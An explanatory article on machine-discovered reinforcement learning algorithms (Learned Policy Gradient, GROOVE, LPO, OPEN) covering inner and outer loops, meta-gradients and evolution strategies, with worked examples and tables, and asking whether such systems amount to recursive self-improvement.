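# Machine-discovered reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether they lead to recursive improvement

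## Learning a learning algorithm: the two loops and what would count as recursion

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. People wrote almost all of the algorithms that make these adjustments, but since the late 2010s researchers have built systems that search for such algorithms automatically. In 2025 one of these systems, DiscoRL, found an algorithm that beat the hand-designed ones on Atari, a standard benchmark of 57 video games.

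I. J. Good speculated in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces current work on recursive self-improvement back to him. A learning algorithm found by a machine looks like a step toward what Good described, since learning algorithms make these machines better. Whether it is one depends on what improved and what the improved thing then helps to produce.

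### Agents, rewards and update rules

Researchers call the learner the *agent* and call what it acts on the *environment*. At each moment, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. One run from start to finish, such as a single game, is an *episode*. The agent picks actions using its *policy*, a function that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each possible action.

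The aim is a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with distant ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value at γ = 0.9 and nine tenths at γ = 0.99. A *value function* is the agent's estimate of the expected return from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state. In modern systems, both the policy and the value function are neural networks, and the numbers in these networks are the agent's parameters.

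An *update rule* turns experience into changes in the parameters. Q-learning is a classic one. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step it applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, α a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. Say the agent valued opening a door at 2.0. It opens the door, receives a reward of 1, and finds itself in a room where its best action has an estimated value of 3.0. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.17. The target contains the agent's own guess of 3.0, which may be wrong. Training a prediction towards a later prediction in this way is *bootstrapping*, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the Q-learning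 rule from the condition that the values of an optimal policy must satisfy from one state to the next.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. If an action led to a higher return than the agent expected, the rule makes that action more likely:

θ ← θ + α (return − expected return) × (slope of the log-probability of the action with respect to θ)

For example, a policy with a single parameter θ might go left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% at θ = 0. Suppose the agent goes left and its return is 2 higher than expected. The slope of the log-probability is 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the parameter rises to 0.1 and the probability of going left rises to about 52.5%. The calculation needs no model of the environment, and *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this as the method's main attraction. Many current algorithms are *actor-critic* methods, in which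 a policy gradient adjusts the policy (the actor) while a learned value function (the critic) supplies the expected return.

This leaves many details open. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) point out in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can supply the true value function in the way a teacher supplies the right answer in supervised learning, so every reinforcement learning algorithm trains towards a proxy for it. Researchers must decide how far into the future this proxy should extend and when it should replace real rewards with the agent's own predictions. A short horizon often speeds up early learning, even in tasks that reward patience, but too short a horizon harms the final policy. Researchers have made these choices mostly by experiment, and the discovery systems aim to automate this slow manual work.

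### The inner loop and the outer loop

The standard way to automate it is to stack one learning process on top of another. In the *inner loop*, an agent learns a task under a given update rule. In the *outer loop*, a slower search changes the rule according to how well agents learn with it. The rule contains adjustable numbers, its *meta-parameters*, written η here to keep them apart from the agent's parameters θ. The outer loop looks for the η that maximises

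J(η) = average, over training tasks, of the return earned by agents that learn with rule η

and a full cycle runs like this: draw some tasks, train agents on them with the current rule, score those agents, change η so that the next agents will score higher. When the outer loop ends, the researchers freeze η and try the rule on *held-out environments*, tasks that played no part in the search.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of learning an algorithm this way. The outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training because every evaluation of a rule is itself a training run. A rule fitted to one set of tasks may also do worse on others. And although people no longer write the algorithm, they still have to choose the training environments and decide which parts of the algorithm can vary.

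That last decision matters a great deal. The most modest systems tune a few settings of a rule that a person wrote. Xu and colleagues tuned the discount factor and λ, a number that sets the balance between collected rewards and the agent's predictions. In one small demonstration, they built a chain of ten steps, half of which gave a steady reward of +0.1 while the other half gave random rewards averaging zero, and let the outer loop learn a separate discount factor for each state. It learned high discount factors where the reward was steady and low ones where it was random, which removed most of the noise from the targets. On Atari, with only one discount factor and one λ per agent, the method set a new record for agents trained on 200 million frames of play.

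A wider search replaces the *loss function*, the formula whose slope gives the direction in which to move the agent's parameters. Learned Policy Optimisation starts from the popular hand-written algorithm PPO and puts a small neural network in place of the term that penalises large changes to the policy. FRODO, the system in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), learns its objective while the agent is still training. Another option is to keep the loss and learn the *optimiser*, the step that turns the slope into a change of parameters. Most people use a hand-written optimiser such as Adam. OPEN is a learned optimiser for reinforcement learning that works on each of the agent's parameters separately. Its inputs include a measure of how dormant the artificial neuron fed by that parameter has become, since agents can lose the ability to learn new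 things as training goes on. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compare several ways of finding such components and note that experiments in this field can take thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is Google's specialised AI chip).

The broadest searches try to learn the whole rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced Learned Policy Gradient, which searches over what the agent should predict as well as how it should learn from the predictions, so even the value function is not specified in advance. This freedom leaves more room for new algorithms, but it also removes structure that people included for a reason. With enough experience, a hand-written policy gradient will usually make some progress on a task its designers never considered, but there is no such assurance for a learned rule.

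### Algorithms that live in a network's activity

"Learning to learn" can also mean training a network to learn new tasks without further changes to its weights. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did this with a recurrent network, a neural network whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next. At each step, the network received the observation, the previous action, the previous reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. A conventional algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights across many tasks, and the weights were then fixed. The network learned each new task through changes in its internal activity, which persisted from episode to episode and reset when the task changed. Because it was trained to maximize total reward over several episodes, the network came to explore early and later exploit what it had found.

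Duan and colleagues tested it on bandit problems, in which a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, the network averaged 6.7 wins, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy with strong theoretical guarantees, and 5.0 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9 wins, against 463.7 for Gittins. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it matched Gittins. The network could therefore represent the better algorithm, but the slow outer training had failed to find it. The quality of a learned algorithm depends on the search that produces it, so one might want to improve the search.

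An RL² agent and its learning algorithm are the same object, so the algorithm can't be moved to a differently built agent, as an explicit update rule can. RL² also suits a narrow family of tasks that take a handful of episodes to learn. Beck and colleagues contrast this *few-shot* setting with the *many-shot* one, where an agent may need tens of thousands of episodes, as on Atari. In 2023 they judged that training a recurrent network over the millions of steps this involves was out of reach. The discovery of general-purpose rules belongs to the many-shot setting.

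### A meta-gradient by hand

Some outer loops improve the rule with *evolution strategies*, which perturb the meta-parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that scored better. Others use a *meta-gradient*, the derivative of the agent's later performance with respect to the meta-parameters. Most update rules are smooth functions of their meta-parameters, so the agent's parameters after an update are also smooth functions of them, and one can compute the meta-gradient by differentiating through the learning step.

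The smallest possible case fits on a napkin. A learner has one parameter, θ, and tries to minimise ½θ². It starts at θ = 1. The slope of ½θ² is θ itself, so one downhill step of size η takes the learner to

θ′ = 1 − η × 1 = 1 − η

Here η is the only meta-parameter. The outer loop wants the loss after the step to be small, so its objective, to be maximised, is J = −½(1 − η)². By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is the effect of θ′ on J multiplied by the effect of η on θ′:

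dJ/dη = (−θ′) × (−1) = 1 − η

The learner starts at θ = 1 with a small η of 0.1, so its step takes it only to 0.9. The meta-gradient is also 0.9, and its positive sign means that a larger η would have been better. An outer step of size 0.5 raises η by 0.45, to 0.55. When the learner starts again at θ = 1 and takes its single step, it lands at 0.45 instead of 0.9. Further outer steps work the same way.

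| Outer steps taken | η | θ after one inner step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.8875 | 0.1125 | 0.006 |

The outer loop is approaching η = 1, which solves this problem in a single step. On a curve three times as steep, η = 1 would move the learner from 1 to −2, further from the minimum than it began. This is a simple example of the transfer problem, because the outer loop tunes the setting for the task it is trained on and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the setting will suit another.

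If the learner takes two steps, η affects both where the second step starts and how long it is, so the derivative must include both effects. In the example, θ becomes (1 − η)², and at η = 0.1 its derivative is −1.8. Counting only the direct effect of the last step gives −0.9, half the true value. Xu and colleagues accepted a similar approximation because the full term takes a lot of computation for a large network, and they report that the immediate effect alone is often enough. Over long training runs, derivatives carried through thousands of updates can also vanish or explode, so designers usually score a rule after a small number of updates. Beck and colleagues note that this biases the search, because the rule that looks best early on need not produce the best agent at the end.

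To guard against noise, Xu and colleagues update the agent on one sample of experience and evaluate the result on a fresh one. They also keep the discount factor used in the evaluation fixed, because otherwise the outer loop could raise its score by changing what the score measures.

### Three questions for every case

The example also shows how easily such systems can be described as recursive, because one learning process repeatedly improved another. Asking three questions about any system of this kind helps identify what is missing for recursion.

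**Does the product perform better?** A *capability gain* is better performance on tasks after a change. For a discovered update rule, the test is whether agents that learn with it outscore agents that learn with existing rules, given equal experience, preferably in held-out environments. This is the easiest of the three questions to answer, and researchers answer it most often.

**Is the product used in making the next one?** "Used" has to mean used as a tool. In the table above, each η is the starting point for the next, but the tool that finds the next is the outer step, which stays fixed at 0.5. Running such an optimiser for another million steps would still be running one optimiser. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*: a system that accumulates optimiser statistics under an unchanged procedure is just executing that procedure.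 Adam, for example, adapts its steps to running averages of past slopes, but nobody would call it recursive.

A discovered update rule gives the agent a better way of learning, so in one sense the improver has already improved, but only once. The outer loop, which produces the update rules, is unchanged. Luo and colleagues describe both Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL this way, with a fixed search improving the learning procedure. The slow training in RL² is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so someone could replace it with a discovered rule and let that rule train the next generation. Until somebody does, there are only two loops, and a person designs the outer one.

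A change produces an *improver gain* if it raises the rate of further improvements with the same resources. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, define the improver as whatever mechanism proposes, evaluates, selects and applies modifications. A fixed improver can also produce a steady run of better products, so, as they warn, such a run does not show that the improver itself has got better.

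Comparing the gains from successive rounds doesn't show whether the improver itself has improved. If one round lifts a score from 50 to 60 and the next from 60 to 65, the improver may have got worse, or points above 60 may be harder to win. A 15-point gain in the later round would be just as unclear if it took ten times the computing power. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proposes a *swap test*, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce on independent tests.

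The napkin example can pass a swap test if someone changes its outer step size from 0.5 to 1. Both versions start from η = 0.1 and take one outer step. The old one brings the learner to 0.45. The new one reaches η = 1 and brings the learner to 0, which is an improver gain. No further gain is possible, because the loss is now zero. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, behave in much the same way. An optimising compiler can compile its own source code, and the result may be a faster compiler, which can then make the next one. But compiling the same source again with the faster version produces the same program, so there is no further speed-up.

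So recursive improvement, a process in which each improved version helps to produce the next, *compounds* only if improver gains persist over generations. Some authors use stricter standards. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "compounding" for improver gains that grow over time, which would take repeated swap tests to show. Luo and colleagues require evidence that the improved improver helped to produce its own next improvement, and that what it had learned from earlier rounds made the difference.

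Even the single comparison is rare. Chen and colleagues read 114 studies in full and found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of those, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran the earlier and later procedures from the same starting points with matched budgets.

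## Learned Policy Gradient: a whole update rule learned in toy worlds

In 2020, DeepMind researchers published Learned Policy Gradient, an update rule that a search had found in tiny artificial worlds. The rule could then train agents to play Atari, and it was the first learned rule to do this without its designers supplying a value function. It never matched the best hand-written algorithms, and DiscoRL, which shares its basic design, has since overtaken it.

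### Tuning a fixed algorithm

Earlier meta-gradient systems adjusted algorithms that people had written. Xu and colleagues applied a meta-gradient to IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that gathers experience on many machines at once. They scored agents on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%, and took the median over 57 Atari games. When games started from positions in human play, IMPALA scored 144.4% with its original discount factor of 0.99. Changing the discount factor to 0.995 by hand raised the score to 211.9%. Using a meta-gradient to adjust both the discount factor and λ during training, with 0.995 as the fixed discount factor for evaluation, raised it to 292.9%. In another common test, where games start with a random number of idle moves, the improvement over the hand-tuned version was smaller, from 257.1% to 287.6%.

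Changing the settings during training also caused a problem, because a value function that has learned to predict rewards over a short horizon becomes wrong as soon as the discount factor rises. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the current settings to the policy and the value function as an extra input. Without that input, an agent with an adaptive discount factor scored 183%, worse than one with the discount factor fixed at 0.995.

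*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) increased the number of tuned settings from two to 21. IMPALA trains on a weighted sum of the value function's prediction error, the policy-gradient term, and a term that keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. The paper's agent, STACX, tuned these three weights along with the discount factor, λ and a setting for how IMPALA corrects for slightly outdated experience. It also trained two extra policies and value functions, each with its own settings, to help the shared part of the network learn useful features. The median Atari score rose from 243% to 364%, and performance kept improving as the meta-gradient controlled more settings. MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, had the best score with that amount of play, at 731%.

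A system like this can tune its underlying algorithm's settings but can't replace the algorithm. Whatever values the 21 settings take, a STACX agent learns a value function that predicts discounted rewards and uses it to weight a policy gradient. Someone also has to build in each new setting. IMPALA caps its correction factors at a hard ceiling, which gives a meta-gradient little signal, so Zahavy and colleagues wrote a "leaky" version that blends capped and uncapped factors, and tuned the blend. When they let the meta-gradient tune the ceiling as well, the median score fell to 301%. The settings are also tuned for one agent in one game, so the next agent has to start over. FRODO, the system from *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, replaced the training target with a neural network, but that network still took in estimates from a value function.

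### What goes into the rule and what comes out

Learned Policy Gradient does without the value function. For each state, its agent produces a policy and a *prediction vector* y, which consists of 30 positive numbers that add up to 1. The designers did not specify what these numbers should predict. An update works like this:

1. The agent acts for 20 steps.
2. For each step, the rule receives the reward, a flag that marks the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, and the prediction vectors for the current state and the next one.
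3. A recurrent network goes through the steps in reverse order, so that later events can influence how it treats earlier actions.
4. For each step, the network outputs a single number π̂ and a target vector ŷ.
5. The agent's parameters move a little in the direction

π̂ × (slope of log π(a|s)) − α_y × (slope of the distance between y(s) and ŷ)

where π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action, α_y sets the weight of the second part, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

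The first part is an ordinary policy gradient with π̂ where a person would write "return minus expected return". The second part moves the agent's predictions towards ŷ.

The rule isn't given the observation or told which action the agent took, so it can train an agent with two actions and a lookup table or one with 18 actions and a deep network. The designers also cleared the recurrent network's memory at the end of each episode. This made it harder for the rule to exploit quirks of particular training worlds, and transfer to new ones improved.

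People still fixed a good deal in advance. The formula in step 5 never changes, and the search controls only π̂ and ŷ. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* considered this choice of candidate rules the paper's main contribution but complained that the paper never explained it well.

### How bootstrapping emerged

At the start of the search, the meta-parameters are random, so ŷ is arbitrary and y carries no useful information. The prediction vector y can help the agent only through π̂. The rule therefore has to learn both sensible targets for y and how to use y in computing π̂, and neither helps without the other.

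Rules did better in the training worlds if they could link actions to much later rewards. Episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps but the rule received only 20 at a time, so a reward that came 100 steps after an action never appeared in the same stretch of play. A rule can get around this by using the prediction at the end of a stretch in place of whatever comes afterwards. Suppose the prediction y is already different in states close to a reward. When a stretch ends in such a state, the rule can build that difference into the targets for the earlier states. When another stretch ends in one of those earlier states, the information moves back again. The search found this form of bootstrapping without anyone writing it into the rule, although the designers made it easier to find by supplying the next state's predictions as an input.

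*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports several tests of what the predictions, y, had come to represent. In one, the designers froze a near-optimal policy in a grid world and let the rule update only y. Some of the 30 numbers in y became large around rewarding objects, and the large values then spread to neighbouring squares, as true values would. In another, they trained a small network to recover the true values from y and tested it on ten held-out grid worlds. At a discount factor of 0.995, the one used to produce y, it did almost as well as a similar network given a conventional value function. At lower discount factors it did much better, although it had 30 numbers to work from and the other network had only one. They also found that two randomly initialised prediction vectors converged to almost the same values under the rule. There is no proof that the rule converges,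 as there is for classical methods in simple settings.

Letting the rule choose what to predict seems to have mattered. A variant called LPG-V, which learned only π̂ and used a conventional value function, did much worse than the full rule on the training worlds. It was not clearly better than A2C, a standard hand-written actor-critic algorithm.

### Fifteen toy worlds, then Atari

The search used five versions of each of three kinds of world.

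| Kind of world | What happens in it | Agent's lifetime, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular grid worlds | Objects worth +1 or −1 have fixed positions | 3 million |
| Random grid worlds | Objects change position every episode | 30 million |
| Delayed chains | The first action decides a reward of +1 or −1 that arrives up to 50 steps later | 1 to 2 million |

Some chains added random rewards along the way, and in one, only two parts of the observation were relevant and the other 20 were meaningless. The outer loop trained 960 agents in parallel, and the search took about 24 hours on a 16-core TPU.

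Training was also unstable. Early rules were nearly random, so they made agents diverge or settle on a single action. The designers restarted any agent whose policy had become completely predictable, penalised rules that produced extreme targets, and ran a small separate search for a good learning rate in each world. When they removed the penalties or the learning-rate search, training tended to break down. LPG-V needed no such penalties, but it converged to a worse rule.

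On most of the training worlds, agents that learned with the finished rule outperformed agents that learned with A2C. The outer loop used A2C, so on those worlds the search produced something better than the algorithm that drove it. A2C uses a value function, so that idea played a part in the search even though the rule had no access to it. The paper notes that any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle run the outer loop, but it does not report trying Learned Policy Gradient there and searching again, which leaves open whether the discovered rule would be better than A2C at finding new rules.

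For Atari, the designers chose the best rule and its settings based on results from two games, Breakout and Boxing, and then trained agents on all 57. The agents beat human scores on only 14 games, so their median score must be below 100% of human performance. STACX reached a median of 364% in the same year. The experiments differ in their details, but not by enough to explain a gap that large. The rule did better than A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham, but was behind it overall. It learned slowly on Breakout and got stuck with a mediocre policy on Yars' Revenge.

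Still, a rule learned only in worlds no more complicated than a small grid could train agents on Atari, which surprised its designers. Performance on Atari also improved as they added training worlds, and the delayed chains helped a lot. They concluded that a larger collection of worlds might be enough to find a general-purpose algorithm.

### Training on the rule's weak spots

The evidence for that conclusion was thin. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that it came from three sets of worlds, which differed in both the number and the kind of worlds they contained. To separate these two effects, they trained Learned Policy Gradient on random samples of grid worlds and tested the resulting rules on Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games. Larger samples gave better rules. But five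 of the hand-made grid worlds from 2020 gave better rules than 64 random ones, so the kind of world matters too.

Their system, GROOVE, looks for instructive worlds automatically. Alongside each agent that learns with the current rule, it trains a second agent in the same world with A2C. At the end it computes

regret = final return of the A2C agent − final return of the agent that used the learned rule

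and adds worlds with high regret to a store of up to 4,000. About half of all new lifetimes take place in worlds from this store and the rest in fresh random ones.

Choosing worlds just because the learned rule scores badly on them would collect many that no agent could solve. Jackson and colleagues also tried measuring regret against perfect play, which gave worse results. They suspect that it favours worlds that are too hard for any algorithm in the time available. A2C also worked better than PPO as the comparison, partly because PPO did worse on the grid worlds themselves. Another reason is that a rule with the form of Learned Policy Gradient can reproduce A2C, so some setting of the meta-parameters should be able to solve any world that A2C can. Such a rule can't reproduce PPO, which goes over each batch of experience several times and clips large changes.

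After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE's rule beat Learned Policy Gradient on 39 Atari games, lost on 17 and tied on Montezuma's Revenge. On four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels at random, it won two, lost one and tied one. Both rules scored below the best hand-designed algorithms on Atari. The new code, which cut the search to three hours on a single graphics card, may have been the most useful result for other researchers.

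GROOVE chooses later training worlds based on the rule's current weaknesses, which is closer to recursion than training on a fixed list of worlds. However, the method for choosing worlds never changes, and it depends on A2C, a hand-written algorithm. Regret can't be high in worlds where A2C learns nothing, so the store will tend to leave out worlds that only a much better rule could solve.

### Five updates at a time

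GROOVE also kept a weakness of the original search. Computing an exact meta-gradient for an agent's final return requires going back through every update the agent ever made and holding them all in memory. In the 2020 experiments, each update used 1,280 steps (20 from each of 64 copies of a world), so a lifetime contained between about 800 and 23,000 updates. The designers carried the gradient through only five updates, which biases the search towards rules that help early on.

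A small calculation shows how a short window can mislead. A learner has two parameters, a and b, and tries to minimise ½a² + 0.005b². It starts at a = 0, which is already perfect, and b = 10, which is far off, so the loss is 0.5. Its measurement of the slope in a contains random noise with a variance of 1. A step of size η multiplies b by 1 − 0.01η and knocks a away from zero by η times the noise. The average loss after one step is

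½η² + ½(1 − 0.01η)²

and this is lowest at about η = 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the damage from the noise levels off while the progress in b adds up. The best constant step size is then about 0.175.

| Step size η | Average loss after 1 step | Average loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49995 | 0.41 |
| 0.175 | 0.514 | 0.06 |

An outer loop that looks one step ahead would choose the small step, and the learner would end up with almost seven times the loss it could have had.

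In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and Liao (2018) analysed a noisy problem of this type and named the bias. They then tuned learning rates for ordinary neural networks with a 100-step window, and the outer loop still chose values several orders of magnitude too small. In reinforcement learning, a short window probably also discourages exploration, because unfamiliar actions tend to reduce reward at first and increase it much later.

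Lengthening the window to reduce bias can add noise. *One Step at a Time* (2021) measured meta-gradients on a small test problem, using a 40-step window as the reference. As the window grew, the average estimate came closer to the reference, but individual estimates varied more. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) adds that there is no reason to expect the bias to shrink steadily as the window grows, because the dynamics of learning are so complex.

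### Rules with a clock

Evolution strategies avoid the window. They need only the final scores of agents that trained under slightly different rules, so a lifetime of 20,000 updates takes no more memory than a lifetime of five. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used evolution strategies to find rules that change over the course of training. Many hand-written algorithms adapt to the time remaining, but the original Learned Policy Gradient had no way to do so. The paper gave it two more inputs, the fraction of training the agent has completed and the logarithm of the total training length.

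The outer loop tested candidate rules in pairs. It added a random perturbation to the meta-parameters for one candidate and subtracted the same perturbation for the other. It then trained an agent with each candidate in the same randomly chosen world and moved the meta-parameters towards the candidate that did better. Reward scales can differ greatly between worlds, so the outer loop recorded only which candidate did better, not by how much.

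To make the comparison fair, Jackson and colleagues also used evolution strategies to train a version of the rule without the clock. The rule with the clock earned higher final returns on held-out grid worlds at every length of training. In a world with sparse rewards, it reached top performance in an eighth of the steps. Agents with long lifetimes varied their actions for longer. They usually scored lower at any given moment than agents with short lifetimes but finished higher. Adding a conventional learning-rate schedule to the rule without the clock made no significant difference.

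Learned Policy Optimisation, the learned variant of PPO, also improved when given a clock that tracked how far training had progressed. The outer loop trained this rule on a single game, the MinAtar version of Space Invaders, yet the rule outperformed PPO on various other MinAtar games and simulated control tasks. Its updates are optimistic and keep the policy varied early in training, then become cautious and narrow the policy towards the end. It often overtook PPO only late in training, which suggests that PPO had settled on a policy too early.

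Jackson and colleagues then used meta-gradients to train the version of Learned Policy Gradient with the clock. This rule scored lower than the one trained with evolution strategies at every length of training, and the size of its updates followed nearly the same schedule in short lifetimes as in long ones. Short-horizon bias would produce this pattern. But evolution strategies scored whole lifetimes while the meta-gradient covered only a short window, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how much of the lifetime it covered. There were few other comparisons, and in 2025 Goldie and colleagues still described a severe lack of them.

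DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl*, is a reason not to blame meta-gradients themselves. It still relies on them and leaves some of the agent's predictions without a set meaning, but it discovers its rule in Atari games and other complex environments instead of toy worlds.

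## Learned Policy Optimisation and OPEN: rules found by evolution

Learned Policy Gradient left almost the whole update rule to the search, and the result fell short of the best hand-written algorithms. Two later systems, both from Oxford-led teams, instead kept most of a successful algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), and used search to replace one part. Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces the penalty on large policy changes, and OPEN replaces the optimiser.

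### PPO and its clipping

A plain policy gradient uses each batch of experience for one update and then discards it. Going over the same batch several times would get more out of it, but the policy then drifts away from the one that collected the data, and the updates can become destructively large. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simple remedy. For every action in the batch, PPO uses two numbers. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The *advantage* A is an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. PPO maximises the average of

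min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the ends of the interval and ε is usually about 0.2.

Suppose the old policy chose an action half the time, and the action's advantage is 1. Raising its probability to 60% raises the objective from 1 to 1.2. Above 60% the objective stays at 1.2, so this action provides no incentive to raise the probability further. With an advantage of −1, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 40%. If the probability moves in the wrong direction, the objective uses the unclipped value because it is the smaller of the two, and the gradient pushes the probability back.

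Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. Using no clipping or penalty scored −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

### Mirror learning

PPO began as a rough approximation to an older method with a proof behind it, and later studies found that it often broke that method's limits on the size of updates. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, gave it a different justification. They described a large family of algorithms that repeatedly choose the new policy with the highest value of

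expected advantage − drift

where the *drift* is a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty can take almost any form, provided that it is never negative, is zero when the policy stays the same, and has zero slope at that point. Kuba and colleagues proved that with any such penalty the expected return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible value.

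The first two conditions prevent the policy from getting worse. Keeping the current policy scores zero, because a policy has no advantage over itself and incurs no penalty. The best new policy must score at least zero, so its expected advantage must be at least as large as its penalty. The third condition prevents the agent from getting stuck. Suppose that changing the policy by a small amount d gains d in expected advantage. If the penalty is 2d, it always exceeds the gain, so the agent never changes its policy. A penalty of 10d² is smaller than the gain whenever d is below 0.1, and the agent scores highest with a change of 0.05.

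PPO belongs to this family. Its clipped objective equals ρA minus the drift

ReLU( [ρ − clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] A )

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, the drift is 0.3, which leaves 1.2 as before.

The proof assumes that the agent knows the exact advantages and finds the best new policy at every update. In practice, agents estimate advantages from samples and take a few gradient steps. The proof also doesn't show which penalty leads to the fastest learning, since even a penalty of zero everywhere meets its conditions. In Schulman and colleagues' tests, a fixed penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which meets the conditions, scored at most 0.72. A version that kept readjusting the penalty's weight reached 0.74, although by Kuba and colleagues' analysis it doesn't meet them. Searching only among mirror learning algorithms therefore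 keeps the proof's guarantees, but the search still has to find the ones that perform well.

### Estimating a slope from final scores

LPO and OPEN both use evolution strategies for the outer loop. As before, J(η) is the score of agents that learn with meta-parameters η. The method draws random perturbations z from a normal distribution, scales them by a small number σ, and estimates

slope of J ≈ (1/nσ) × [ J(η + σz₁) z₁ + … + J(η + σzₙ) zₙ ]

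Perturbations that scored well count for more in the sum, so η moves towards them. Strictly speaking, this is the slope of a slightly blurred J, averaged over nearby values of η. Testing each perturbation together with its mirror image reduces the noise, and each pair then contributes

z × [ J(η + σz) − J(η − σz) ] / 2σ

The one-parameter learner from the earlier meta-gradient example had J = −½(1 − η)², with a slope of exactly 0.9 at η = 0.1. Three random pairs with σ = 0.1 might give these estimates:

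| z | J(η + σz) | J(η − σz) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.320 | −0.500 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | −0.361 | −0.451 | 0.225 |
| −1.5 | −0.551 | −0.281 | 2.025 |
| Average | | | 1.050 |

In this example every estimate equals 0.9z², and z² averages 1, so with enough pairs the result approaches 0.9.

Evolution uses only final scores, so the outer loop doesn't need to cut lifetimes short. But it took six training runs to get a rough slope for a single meta-parameter, while the meta-gradient method got the exact slope from one run. With many meta-parameters, each pair of runs tests only one of many directions.

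Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that evolution strategies scale well across many machines, which need to exchange only scores. With 1,440 parallel workers, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. Each score took one episode because they were training policies directly, whereas scoring an update rule requires training an agent in full. One way to reduce this computation is *persistent evolution strategies*, which *Celo2* (2026) uses to train optimisers. It updates the rule after each short segment of training but carries the learner and the accumulated perturbations forward, so the gradient estimates stay unbiased.

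### A penalty learned on one robot

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues replaced PPO's drift with a small neural network. For each action the network receives eight inputs: 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)², log ρ, (log ρ)², and each of these multiplied by the advantage. All eight are zero when the policy hasn't changed, and since the network has no constant terms, its output is then zero too. A last step subtracts a tiny threshold and turns negative values into zero. This makes the penalty non-negative and flat around the current policy, so it is a valid drift whatever weights the search chooses.

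The search started close to PPO because the designers added PPO's drift penalty to the network's output. If that penalty had been the best available, the search could have left the network's contribution at zero.

Lu and colleagues trained LPO on a single task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. They tested 32 candidates in each of 672 generations, for a total of about 21,500 complete training runs of 30 million steps each. The simulator, Brax, runs thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics card, so the whole search took two days on four cards. The network's small size, 1,152 weights, also helped.

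LPO then beat PPO on most of eight Brax tasks, including a humanoid and a robot arm. The designers kept the task-specific settings that other people had chosen for PPO. LPO also beat PPO on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using settings the designers had tuned for PPO. Walking robots and small arcade games have little in common, so the rule transferred well beyond its single training task. Lu and colleagues also trained penalties on other single tasks, and these generally looked similar.

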